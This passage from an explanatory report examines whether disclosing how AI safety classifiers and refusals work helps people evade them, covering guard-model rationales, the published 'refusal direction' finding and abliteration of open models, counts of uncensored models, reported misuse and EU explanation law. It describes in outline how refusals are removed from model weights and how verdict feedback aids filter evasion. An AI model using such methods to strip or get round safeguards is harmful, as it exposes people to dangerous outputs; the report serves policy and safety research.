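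The raw reasoning could reduce that uncertainty, because a model reasoning about a policy is likely to restate parts of it. Showing rationales is therefore riskier for an operator with a public guard and a private policy than for one whose guard and policy are both public. A wholly private guard, such as Safety Reasoner, gives the operator the most control. Users can't generate its explanations themselves, though they can still learn from its verdicts.

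### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether showing people a guard's rationales helps them evade it. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works on interpreting language models for safety, lists defence against attacks informed by interpretation as an open problem. Attackers have evaded guards using only their verdicts, so a high success rate among people who had seen rationales would not show that the rationales helped.

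In a controlled test, researchers would randomly assign people to see either the verdict alone or the verdict with a category, highlighted words or a written rationale. Everyone would try to evade the same private guard model, with the same harmful goals and number of attempts. Judges who did not know which group a message came from would decide whether it was still harmful.

One more group should receive rationales that another language model wrote from the policy and the verdict, without seeing the guard's reasoning. If these helped people evade the guard as much as its own rationales did, the benefit would come from learning the policy or from having a plausible suggestion, and making rationales less faithful would not protect against evasion.

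The study would have to be large. If 10% of people succeeded with verdicts alone, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. They would also need to assign the same kinds of explanation to innocent users whose requests were wrongly blocked, to find out which kinds help those users more than they help attackers.

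## Did publishing how models refuse help people remove refusals?

People have made thousands of downloadable models that rarely refuse requests by using a published finding about how chatbots refuse. Publishing the finding very probably made this method popular. It is much less certain that publication gave people anything they couldn't already get, because there were other cheap ways to remove refusals.

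The safeguard here is the chatbot's own training rather than a separate guard model, and people defeat it by changing the model instead of the message. This is not strictly evasion, but it raises the same question of whether explaining a safeguard helps people get past it. The explanation came from outside researchers, not an operator, and described how models generally refuse requests rather than why a model blocked a particular one.

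### The refusal direction

A language model internally represents the text of a request as long lists of numbers. Many concepts correspond to a direction, a fixed pattern across a whole list that can be strong, weak or absent. Similarly, a ship's latitude measures how far north or south it is, regardless of its position east or west.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that refusal has a direction of this kind. They had first tried to trace the individual parts of the network that produce refusals, but they learned little from this, so they looked for a broader pattern. They posted their results on an online forum for AI safety research on 27 April 2024.

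When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the models largely stopped refusing requests involving ten kinds of harm, from fraud to physical injury. When they strengthened it, the models began to refuse harmless requests. These effects show that the pattern helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed in June 2024 and reports the same result for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

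The researchers did not claim to have explained refusal completely. They did not know how a model gets from the words of a request to the pattern, or from the pattern to the words of a refusal. They called the pattern the "refusal direction" for convenience, but thought it might represent something else, such as "harm" or "danger". They were unsure whether future models would work the same way.

Later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline. Some were harmful, while others were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated it as if it had a body. Each set had its own refusal direction. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, which puts them roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart.

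Despite these differences, strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a shared core of internal features, with more specialised features shaping the wording.

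Suppressing the direction for safety refusals removed most of those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or impossible, or that treated the model as human. A single direction therefore doesn't explain everything that makes a model decline. This matters little to someone who wants to remove safeguards, because most of the remaining refusals were not safeguards.

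### With the weights and without them

People who have a model's weights can edit the model, and the finding gave them something specific to change. Editing a model to suppress its refusal direction soon became known as abliteration, a blend of "ablation" (removing part of a system) and "obliteration". It changes the model permanently and doesn't require further training.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveys altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It contrasts altering a model with jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get around the model's refusals. A company can patch its own service against a jailbreak, but it can't recall an altered copy of a model from someone's computer.

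People who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't edit it, so they can't use the finding directly to remove its refusals. The 2024 paper also doesn't establish whether closed models, whose weights are private, refuse by the same mechanism. An attacker could study an open model as a substitute, but in the malware experiments, attacks carried over unevenly from one model to another.

These people also have methods that require no knowledge of a model's internals. In a 2026 commentary in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal, Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, discussed a test of 27 models with terrorism-related requests. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised the share that models complied with from 17% to 42%.

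The finding may matter most to people with no interest in how models work. Once one person has edited an open model and shared it, anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. Other people also offer such models as online services, which don't require a powerful computer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use models without safeguards, identified 52 web applications built on such models. Mainstream services seldom offer them, however. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among 529 models on a large service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

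### Why the researchers thought publication was safe

Arditi and colleagues concluded in their post that publishing would not add to the risk. Their main argument was that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on selected examples) could already remove safeguards cheaply. They also pointed out that for every chat model they had studied, the developer had released the base model, an earlier version without safety training. Anyone could therefore download a model that had never learned to refuse, although a base model is less convenient because it continues a text instead of answering questions.

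The researchers also expected publication to do some good by showing how fragile safety training was. This could inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage work on sturdier safeguards. Other researchers have since tried to harden models against this kind of edit. The full paper was slightly less reassuring than the post. In it, the researchers conceded that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open models.

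The evidence on fine-tuning supports their main argument. Both *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and the commentary in CTC Sentinel cite an experiment that removed most refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. The commentary puts the resulting refusal rate at about 1%. It also cites an experiment in which a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model. Outsiders could not edit that model's weights directly, but they could fine-tune it through a service the company sold.

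Two years after the post, Hadley still calls fine-tuning the cheapest route. But fine-tuning also requires suitable examples, a machine that can train the model, and some skill to avoid spoiling the model's other abilities. Abliteration avoids the training, which Lin and colleagues consider the more expensive step. The two assessments may not conflict, since a few dollars is trivial to a company or a research group, while the trouble of training a model could put off a hobbyist.

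One reader commenting on the original post doubted that anyone who carefully compared all the available methods would choose this one over well-tuned fine-tuning. Others replied that people's enthusiasm for the technique suggested it let them do something new or work faster.

### What Neel Nanda concluded later

Neel Nanda, who supervised the research, revisited the question in a later comment on the post, when Hugging Face hosted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. He had originally thought publication was clearly fine because anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and one such person could supply everyone else.

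Nanda wrote, "I was wrong on that one," because there turned out to be real demand. Nanda guessed that people preferred the new method to fine-tuning because it was easier and cheaper, especially for hobbyists with little computing power, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it.

Nanda added in the same comment that open models without refusals would have been available anyway, and that publication had made no big difference to this. Nanda had hoped publication would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards of open models are, and thought it probably had, but did not know whether this awareness had changed anything. Nanda thought the effect on research outweighed all of this, saying the work had inspired at least some research at every leading AI company.

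The two halves of this assessment are compatible, because one is about how many people wanted an easier method and the other is about whether the result was obtainable. Nanda originally assumed that anyone who cared enough would fine-tune, but many people evidently cared enough to use an easy method and either would not have fine-tuned or preferred not to. Nanda also argued that one competent person can supply everyone else, and that point still stands.

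Nanda's admission is more credible than his reassurance, because it counts against research he supervised and the number of abliterated models supports it. The reassurance is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and he has a stake in the answer. It may well be right, but he gives no data for it in the comment.

### What the counts include

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. That tenfold rise is probably much faster than the site's overall growth. Lin and colleagues put the number of language models on the site at about 700,000 in June 2024, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* put the number of models of all kinds at over 2 million in September 2025.

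Other counts use different definitions. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted models under three labels that all mean someone has removed the safeguards. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, counted only abliterated models.

| Source | Date of count or publication | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
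| Lin and colleagues | August 2025 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggest removed safeguards | 8,608 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 5,000 |

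The two largest numbers are also the oldest, so the differences between rows come more from definitions than from dates. Lin and colleagues inferred whether a model lacked safeguards from its ancestry and training data. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, was an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral that nobody had removed anything from. The search terms behind the 8,608 repositories included "roleplay", which might also describe a model with its safeguards intact.

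Sources also do not always use the word "abliterated" in the same way. Most use it for edits based on the refusal direction, but the commentary in CTC Sentinel defines it as removing a model's capacity to refuse, and says there is no single method. The commentary reports that two "stripped" models complied with 89% and 100% of requests but does not specify how they were stripped, so those figures do not measure how well edits based on the refusal direction work.

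The number of repositories also overstates the number of separate edits, because people upload the same model again in compressed or repackaged form. In the 2025 survey, 47.5% of repositories were labelled as compressed versions, but these accounted for only 10.1% of downloads. A single account hosted 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. All 8,608 repositories together had about 43 million recorded downloads, compared with 38 million for one popular unmodified model. Download counts may also overstate the number of users, since the same person may download a model several times.

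#### The jump from 19.2% to 80.0%

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested whether the altered models answered requests that others refuse. On 50 unsafe prompts, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. These figures describe 25 models, not 8,608, and are not specific to abliteration.

Of the 20 modified models, 15 had "abliterated" in their names. At least four of those had also been fine-tuned, and several of the most compliant models combined abliteration with fine-tuning. The most compliant model was a merge, made by blending the weights of several models. The 80.0% is therefore an average across different techniques.

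The average for unmodified models comes from only five models. One of them, a version of Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%. Judging by their names, only four of the modified models were altered versions of one of these five, so the comparison is mostly between different models rather than the same model before and after modification. Differences between the models could easily have changed the size of the 60-point gap, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it.

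The prompts also ranged from requests for help with violence or fraud to requests that would be unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. The survey counted partial answers as compliance and did not measure whether an answer would have worked. It describes the modified models as performing about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but its only direct evidence is that few of their answers were errors (0.6%) or nonsense (2.6%). Hadley's commentary warns that models with refusals removed can perform measurably worse.

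The test shows that people who download these models usually get a model that complies, as labelled. It can't show whether they would have got one without the 2024 publication, because fine-tuned models can comply just as readily.

### Would these models have existed anyway?

NCITE reports that no abliterated models existed in 2023, which is expected because the term came into use only after the 2024 post. The rise from zero is good evidence that the post led people to use abliteration, but much weaker evidence that it increased the total number of models without refusals.

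Suppose people have made 6,000 abliterated models, and without the publication they would have made 4,500 of them by fine-tuning instead. Publication then added 1,500 models with refusals removed. If people would have fine-tuned all 6,000, it added none, and if they would have fine-tuned none, it added 6,000. Hugging Face would list 6,000 abliterated models in all three cases, so its count doesn't show how many models publication added.

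The number of additional models is an imperfect measure because, for a person looking for a model without refusals, the first working version matters far more than the fiftieth. Publication could have led to many more versions without changing what anyone could obtain, or it could have added only a few but made a powerful new model available without safeguards weeks earlier. Hadley notes that people have removed refusals from large open models within days of release, but gives no comparable figure for the period before April 2024.

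#### The case that publication had an effect

Abliteration clearly came from research on how models refuse. Lin and colleagues describe it as a method that exploits the discovery that refusals depend on a specific direction. People who could have fine-tuned their models chose abliteration instead, and NCITE found that Hugging Face now has more abliterated models than models whose safeguards people removed in other ways. So many people presumably prefer abliteration because it is easier, and people usually do more of something when it becomes easier.

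The timing also fits, since the number of modified models in the 2025 survey grew fastest in the second half of 2024, soon after the post and the paper. The effect may have grown since then. The NPR report on WYSU describes newer software that automates abliteration, so people without expertise can now do what once required a specialist. Other people wrote this software, but it depends on the earlier discovery.

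#### The case that it changed little

The same survey shows that the growth began in mid-2023, almost a year before the post, after the release of popular open models. Further waves followed later releases, so the surge in late 2024 could reflect the supply of new models to modify. The survey also found that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, and suggests this was because fewer notable models were coming out.

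If the number of abliterated models rose steeply during that slowdown in the total, some of them probably took the place of fine-tuned ones. The evidence for this is weak because no source gives both the abliterated count and the total for the same months with the same search terms, and the tenfold rise that NPR reports includes most of a year after the survey ended.

Other researchers were close to the same result. Before April 2024, one group had posted a demonstration that got past one model's refusal of a single request, and another researcher had published an early version of the idea that damaged the model too much to be useful. Arditi and colleagues made an advance by finding a version that worked reliably and left the model coherent. Someone else would probably have found one soon, so not publishing might have delayed the technique by only months.

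#### Weighing the two

Publication probably led people to make more models without refusals, and to make them faster, because it made refusals easier to remove for people with modest skills and equipment. People's evident preference for the new method supports this. A determined person could probably have gotten such a model anyway, because fine-tuned models and base models were already available to download in 2023, before the method existed. This evidence doesn't show how large the effect was.

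A better estimate would count the versions of each new open model that had refusals removed, by any method, within the same length of time after its release. Comparing models released before and after April 2024 would then show whether people made these versions sooner or in greater numbers. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of the publication, because computers, software and interest in open models all changed at the same time.

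It is also hard to separate the effect of the finding from the effect of the practical help that accompanied it, because the post included a working demonstration and others added software and tutorials. Hobbyists would have learned much less from a bare statement that refusal depends on one direction, but experts could have worked out the rest. Whether researchers should release a finding separately from its code is a question about publication in general.

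### From fewer refusals to actual harm

A model's harmful answers do no harm until someone acts on them, and there is little evidence about how often people do. When NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of Congress in September 2026, a chatbot gave step-by-step plans for a terrorist attack and encouraged the person asking to go ahead. The demonstration doesn't show whether the plans would have worked or how many people have made similar requests in earnest. People run these models on their own computers, where nobody else sees their requests, so a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

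The evidence of misuse is better for models without safeguards in general. Besides the web applications, Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source programs built on such models and 32 related listings on three underground forums. The most common uses included erotic role-play, uncensored chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. The study included models made by fine-tuning, merging and compression as well as abliteration, so it doesn't show how much of this use depended on the refusal direction.

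Hadley cites Tech Against Terrorism's records of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools, but Hadley does not say whether any was an abliterated model. Some may have been ordinary chatbots, which still answer many harmful requests.

Models without guardrails also have some benign uses. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use them to simulate possible attacks. Some people object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss.

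The NPR report directly links the technique to criminal intent in one case. A cybercrime forum user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended software that automates abliteration. The report does not say whether the first user tried it, or whether a fine-tuned model would have worked as well.

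## What must operators explain, and can they safely explain less?

Several EU laws require operators to explain some of their decisions. These laws cover only some safety classifiers, and they usually require much less detail than the per-feature scores that helped attackers in experiments. Operators can therefore often withhold some of the detail they could provide. Whether this improves security depends on what the classifier relies on, and some ways of explaining less do more harm to honest users than to persistent attackers.

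### Reasons for a moderation decision

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online content. Article 17, in the text that the Council of the EU published in 2022, applies to hosting services, such as social networks and cloud storage, which store information that users provide. If a hosting service removes or demotes something, or suspends an account or payments, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to cover:

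- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether software detected the content or took the decision;
- which law or contract term the content breaks, and why;
- how the user can contest the decision.

The list does not include scores, thresholds or weights. Article 17 requires operators to explain why the content breaks a rule, not why the classifier flagged it. A moderator who knew nothing about the model could give that explanation: "This post promises guaranteed returns on an investment, which our fraud policy forbids." A bare label such as "fraud" probably falls short, because it gives no facts and does not explain how the rule applies.

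The two questions are harder to separate when software makes the decision alone, because the "facts and circumstances" may then be whatever triggered the classifier. Article 17 requires reasons to be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and precise enough for the user to contest the decision. An operator might argue that a risk of evasion is one of those circumstances, but the article doesn't settle whether it is.

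Under one exception aimed at people who abuse the service, operators owe no statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the law's preamble describes as content spread by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. These senders are the most likely to use a stated reason to improve their next attempt. But the exception is narrow. It leaves out political propaganda and malware that isn't spread as mass advertising, and it would be hard to apply to a fraudster who sends a few careful messages.

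The exception is also circular, because the operator decides whether it applies and may use the same classifier to do so. If a spam filter mistakes a small trader's advertisements for a bot campaign, the trader gets no reasons, even though they might have exposed the mistake. The trader can still go to court, but with little idea what to argue.

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public, searchable database. Anyone can therefore read the reasons given to other users and look for patterns in thousands of them without getting a post blocked. They would learn little from standard categories, especially without seeing the posts, but much more from free text that names the phrase behind each block.

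Platforms could give more detail more safely when they answer complaints. The rules require platforms other than small ones to let users complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, which must include reasons. A platform could give a short reason at first, then a fuller one if a person reviews the content, judges that it isn't harmful and finds the complaint justified. A fraudster who wanted the fuller reason would have to show the fraud to a human reviewer.

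### Information about automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU considered how much information that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

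An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should give her far more, including the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to supply a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers. Disclosing this much about a safety classifier would come close to publishing the model.

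The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. The Court suggested that, for a profile like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

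That is a counterfactual explanation. It helps security by keeping the formula private, but weakens it by telling the person what to change. Otto and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, a single exact counterfactual also reveals a linear model. But the Court did not require the smallest change or an exact one, so an operator could describe the effect of a change approximately.

The words "actually applied" limit what an operator can offer as an explanation. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that she was creditworthy, although the score that led to the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. The Court held that the company must explain any such difference. Some guard models may produce fluent explanations that do not reflect the real basis for their verdicts. By the same reasoning, such explanations would probably not satisfy the law.

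#### Can an operator refuse because its method is secret?

An operator that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data cannot simply refuse to explain. It must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person who asked may see. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

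The judgment does not discuss evasion. An operator could argue that its detection rules are trade secrets, since much of their value depends on secrecy, or that disclosing them would harm the people the classifier protects. The same authority or court would hear both arguments. Member states can also restrict the right of access by law to prevent crime, among other purposes, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

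#### Which classifiers does the GDPR reach?

The right applies only if the decision is about a person, uses that person's data, involves no real human judgement and affects them significantly. A fraud detector that makes a bank close someone's account could easily meet all four conditions. A filter that holds back one email rarely would, and a malware detector usually classifies a file rather than a person.

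A company that only supplies scores may still be covered. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the earlier SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer. A vendor of fraud scores could also be covered, even though its client is the one that closes the account.

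These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have changed Article 22. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. A draft report in the European Parliament also kept most of the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their position on 21 October 2026, but they still had to negotiate with Parliament. Until the two agree, the existing text and the Court's reading of it apply.

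### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has one rule on explanation for the organisations that use an AI system and another for the people it affects. Both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. It does not require developers to publish this information. Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if other EU law does not already provide the same right.

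Most safety classifiers fall outside both articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, employment, credit, policing and migration, but not ordinary content moderation, spam filtering or antivirus software. The entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The list does include software that monitors students for cheating during exams, and students who want to cheat have a reason to find out how it works.

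The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law, amended the timetable in 2026. In May, Parliament and the member states agreed on new starting dates for the high-risk rules (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The member states adopted the law on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the EU adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and it entered into force on 27 July. The Commission had originally proposed postponing the rules for the listed uses to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so few people are likely to get an explanation under it before those rules apply.

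### An exception for information that enables manipulation

Regulation 2019/1150 governs relations between online platforms and the businesses that use them. Article 5 requires search engines and marketplaces to describe the main factors that determine how they rank results. Article 5(6) directly addresses gaming by specifying that they need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

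This exception depends on what disclosure would lead to, whereas the DSA's depends on the kind of content the operator has blocked. A search engine that merely feared manipulation would not meet its demanding standard, and few of the experiments in this field could supply the evidence needed, because they seldom isolate the effect of an explanation. The exception covers only the duty to describe rankings. A marketplace could use it to withhold the signs it uses to demote fraudulent listings, but not to avoid giving reasons under the DSA.

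The P2B Regulation was still in force in late October 2026, but it may be repealed. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists repeal of the whole regulation among the Commission's proposals, and the repeal was still in the title of a compromise text from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers would first have to amend the Digital Markets Act, which takes its definitions of services such as search engines from this regulation. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the wider package was still only a proposal on 22 October. Repeal would remove both the duty to describe rankings and the exception to it, so it would not by itself force operators to reveal more.

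The table is a rough guide to which classifiers the three main duties reach. Courts have yet to consider many of these cases.

| Classifier | DSA, Article 17 | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for posts on a platform | Yes, except mass deceptive advertising | Only if the effect on the person is significant | No |
| Email spam filter | Unclear | Rarely | No |
| Antivirus program on a user's computer | No | Rarely | No |
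| Fraud score that makes a bank close an account | No | Often | No |
| Guard model for a chatbot | Unclear | Rarely | Not usually |
| Detector of cheating in exams | No | Possibly | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

Article 17 may not cover email and chatbots because it was written for services that store and display users' content. When a guard model blocks a chatbot request, the user doesn't get an answer, but no post of theirs is removed. The GDPR would be more likely to apply if the operator then closed the user's account.

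### Ways of explaining less

Operators can make explanations less detailed, delay them, or show them to fewer people. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from research on attacks that copy models or extract private data, which Oksuz and colleagues reviewed. There is even less evidence on what honest users lose. Nadeem and colleagues found that only 14% of the security studies that offered explanations to users tested those explanations with users.

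In the example filter from the first section, feature A adds 2.0 to the score, B adds 1.0, C subtracts 1.5, and the filter blocks anything that scores above 1.5.

#### Giving only the category

Suppose the filter blocks a message containing A and B, and the sender learns only that it looked like fraud. An honest sender can deny the fraud but won't know what to change. If A is an innocent phrase, they may rewrite half the message and still leave A in.

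A fraudster learns little from a category label but can keep testing changes against the classifier's verdict. In Lowd and Meek's simulations, that feedback was enough for spammers to evade the filter.

#### Naming fewer features

The operator could mention A and B but never C. This protects the filter, because a sender who knew about C could add it and get the message through with everything suspicious still in it. Most honest senders would lose little by not being told about C, unless it were real evidence of innocence, such as proof of who sent the message.

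Hiding B as well would be worse for honest senders. They could still get past the example filter by removing A, but many filters block a message for any one of several reasons. A sender who is told only one reason at a time may be blocked repeatedly, and each attempt will make them look more like someone probing the filter.

Naming fewer features does not stop an attacker from copying the model. When Magara and colleagues chose features at random instead of using the ones SHAP picked as important, their copies were almost as accurate on average. The evidence for limiting counterfactuals is stronger. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who received several different counterfactuals for each input made better copies than those who received one. But several different counterfactuals would also give an honest user more ways to correct a mistake.

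#### Adding noise

An operator can also add random errors to its explanations. The trouble is that honest users ask once and attackers can ask many times. Suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to each feature's attribution. In a single explanation, B will appear to matter more than A about 24% of the time, so roughly one honest sender in four gets misleading advice. If an attacker can collect 25 explanations with fresh noise and average them, the standard deviation falls by a factor of five:

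$$\sigma_{25} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{25}} = \frac{1.0}{5} = 0.2$$

The attacker would then put B above A only about once in 5,000 attempts. The operator could return the same noise for the same input, but an attacker might get fresh noise by changing the input trivially.

Experiments with adding noise to explanations have had very different results. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of a model-copying attack by 0.49 percentage points on one set of images and 0.65 on another. In a different study, a combination of clipping, masking and noise cut leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations and the model lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Knowing who was in the training data doesn't help an evader, though. Noise can hide a subtle statistical trace and still leave intact the general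 direction of the explanation, which is all an evader needs.

Counterfactuals that meet a formal privacy standard called differential privacy protected better against copying. Attackers' copies were little better than those made without counterfactuals, and users kept some of the benefit. Neither experiment tested evasion. Deliberate noise may also be hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied", particularly if it points a quarter of users to the wrong feature.

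Altering a model's confidence scores achieves little if its explanations are left unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence called MemGuard, which alters the scores to hide who was in the training data. Attackers who also had explanations still scored between 0.872 and 0.885 at identifying those people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator has to consider together everything it releases, including the verdict.

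#### Delaying the explanation

Delaying explanations slows down anyone who has to read one before making the next attempt. If an attack needs ten rounds of feedback and each explanation takes a day, the attack takes at least ten days, and the operator may have retrained the classifier by then. However, an attacker with many accounts can run several attempts in parallel and still gets each verdict immediately.

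If a platform delays its explanation, an honest user's concert announcement or reply to a customer may no longer be worth sending. The law also limits delay. Under the DSA, a platform must give its statement of reasons no later than the date the restriction begins, so it cannot save its reasons for a weekly summary. The GDPR leaves more room for delay because it normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request.

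#### Limiting the number of explanations

A limit of, say, five explanations a month would hardly affect most honest users, but those who need explanations most would run out first. These are heavy users, such as journalists, shops and security researchers, and people whose dialect or subject repeatedly triggers false alarms.

The limit works best against attacks that need hundreds of explanations from one account. Oksuz and colleagues identify two weaknesses. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, so a limit of five explanations per account still allows 500 across a hundred accounts. An attacker also needs fewer explanations when each one is more informative, and someone who makes only a few requests looks like an ordinary user. A limit therefore works better with brief reasons than with exact counterfactuals or gradients. It also doesn't prevent a single explanation from revealing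 how to get a particular message through.

#### Keeping the details for auditors

The operator could give users a short reason and let auditors or regulators see the features, weights and error rates. Auditors can find faults that no individual user would notice, such as a filter that blocks messages in one dialect twice as often as those in another. But audits happen after the fact and serve users in general, so they don't directly help someone whose message is blocked today. That person has to trust that the audit is thorough.

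EU law already uses this arrangement in several places. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires disputed secrets to go to an authority or court before the customer sees any of them. The DSA lets regulators require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. It also gives approved researchers access to some of those platforms' data, but a platform can ask for a request to be changed if granting it would create "significant vulnerabilities" in its security.

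An outsider still sees the verdicts and short reasons, and learns more only if the details leak. Oksuz and colleagues recommend the usual protections for sensitive records: limiting each person to the access they need, encrypting reports, deleting them after a set time and logging who opens them. These measures do not stop attackers who derive explanations themselves.

### The argument over secrecy

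Operators often say that people would game a system if they knew how it made decisions. Legal scholars disagree about how often this is true. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describe decision-making as a series of moves. An operator uses a measurable sign of a quality it can't observe, people change their behaviour to produce or avoid that sign, and the operator changes the system in response. Secrecy is one of the moves an operator can make, and each move has drawbacks for accuracy, fairness and people's freedom to act.

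Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a system in fewer situations than operators claim, even after substantial disclosure. To identify those situations, they ask how closely the sign a system relies on is tied to what the operator cares about, how easily people can change that sign, and whether changing it leads to a wrong decision.

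Computer scientists have studied the same problem with models of people who respond to rules. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues have the operator publish its rule $f$ first. A person with features $x$ then changes them to whatever $y$ gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the change, $c(x,y)$:

$$\max_{y}\; f(y) - c(x, y)$$

The operator knows that people will do this, and picks a rule that will still be accurate afterwards.

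An invented marketplace shows how this can work. Three honest sellers have trust scores of 5, 6 and 7, and three fraudsters have scores of 2, 3 and 4. Passing identity checks can raise anyone's score by up to two points, and everyone will do only as much of this as they need to get in.

| Threshold | What sellers know or can do | Honest sellers admitted | Fraudsters admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody adapts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
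| 5 | Everyone knows the threshold | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 7 | Everyone knows the threshold | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 7 | Everyone thinks it is 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 7 | Everyone knows it, and fraudsters can add three points | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Publishing a threshold of 5 lets in the fraudsters with scores of 3 and 4, who can raise their scores to reach it. An operator who expects people to adapt can instead publish a threshold of 7, which every honest seller can reach but no fraudster can.

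Hiding that threshold leads to more wrong decisions. If the sellers believe it is 5, the honest ones with scores of 5 and 6 see no reason to do the extra checks, and the marketplace turns them away. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the real one. In the example, it is two wrong decisions out of six, or a third. The paper also identifies conditions under which this difference is certain to be above zero, so the operator makes fewer errors by disclosing the rule.

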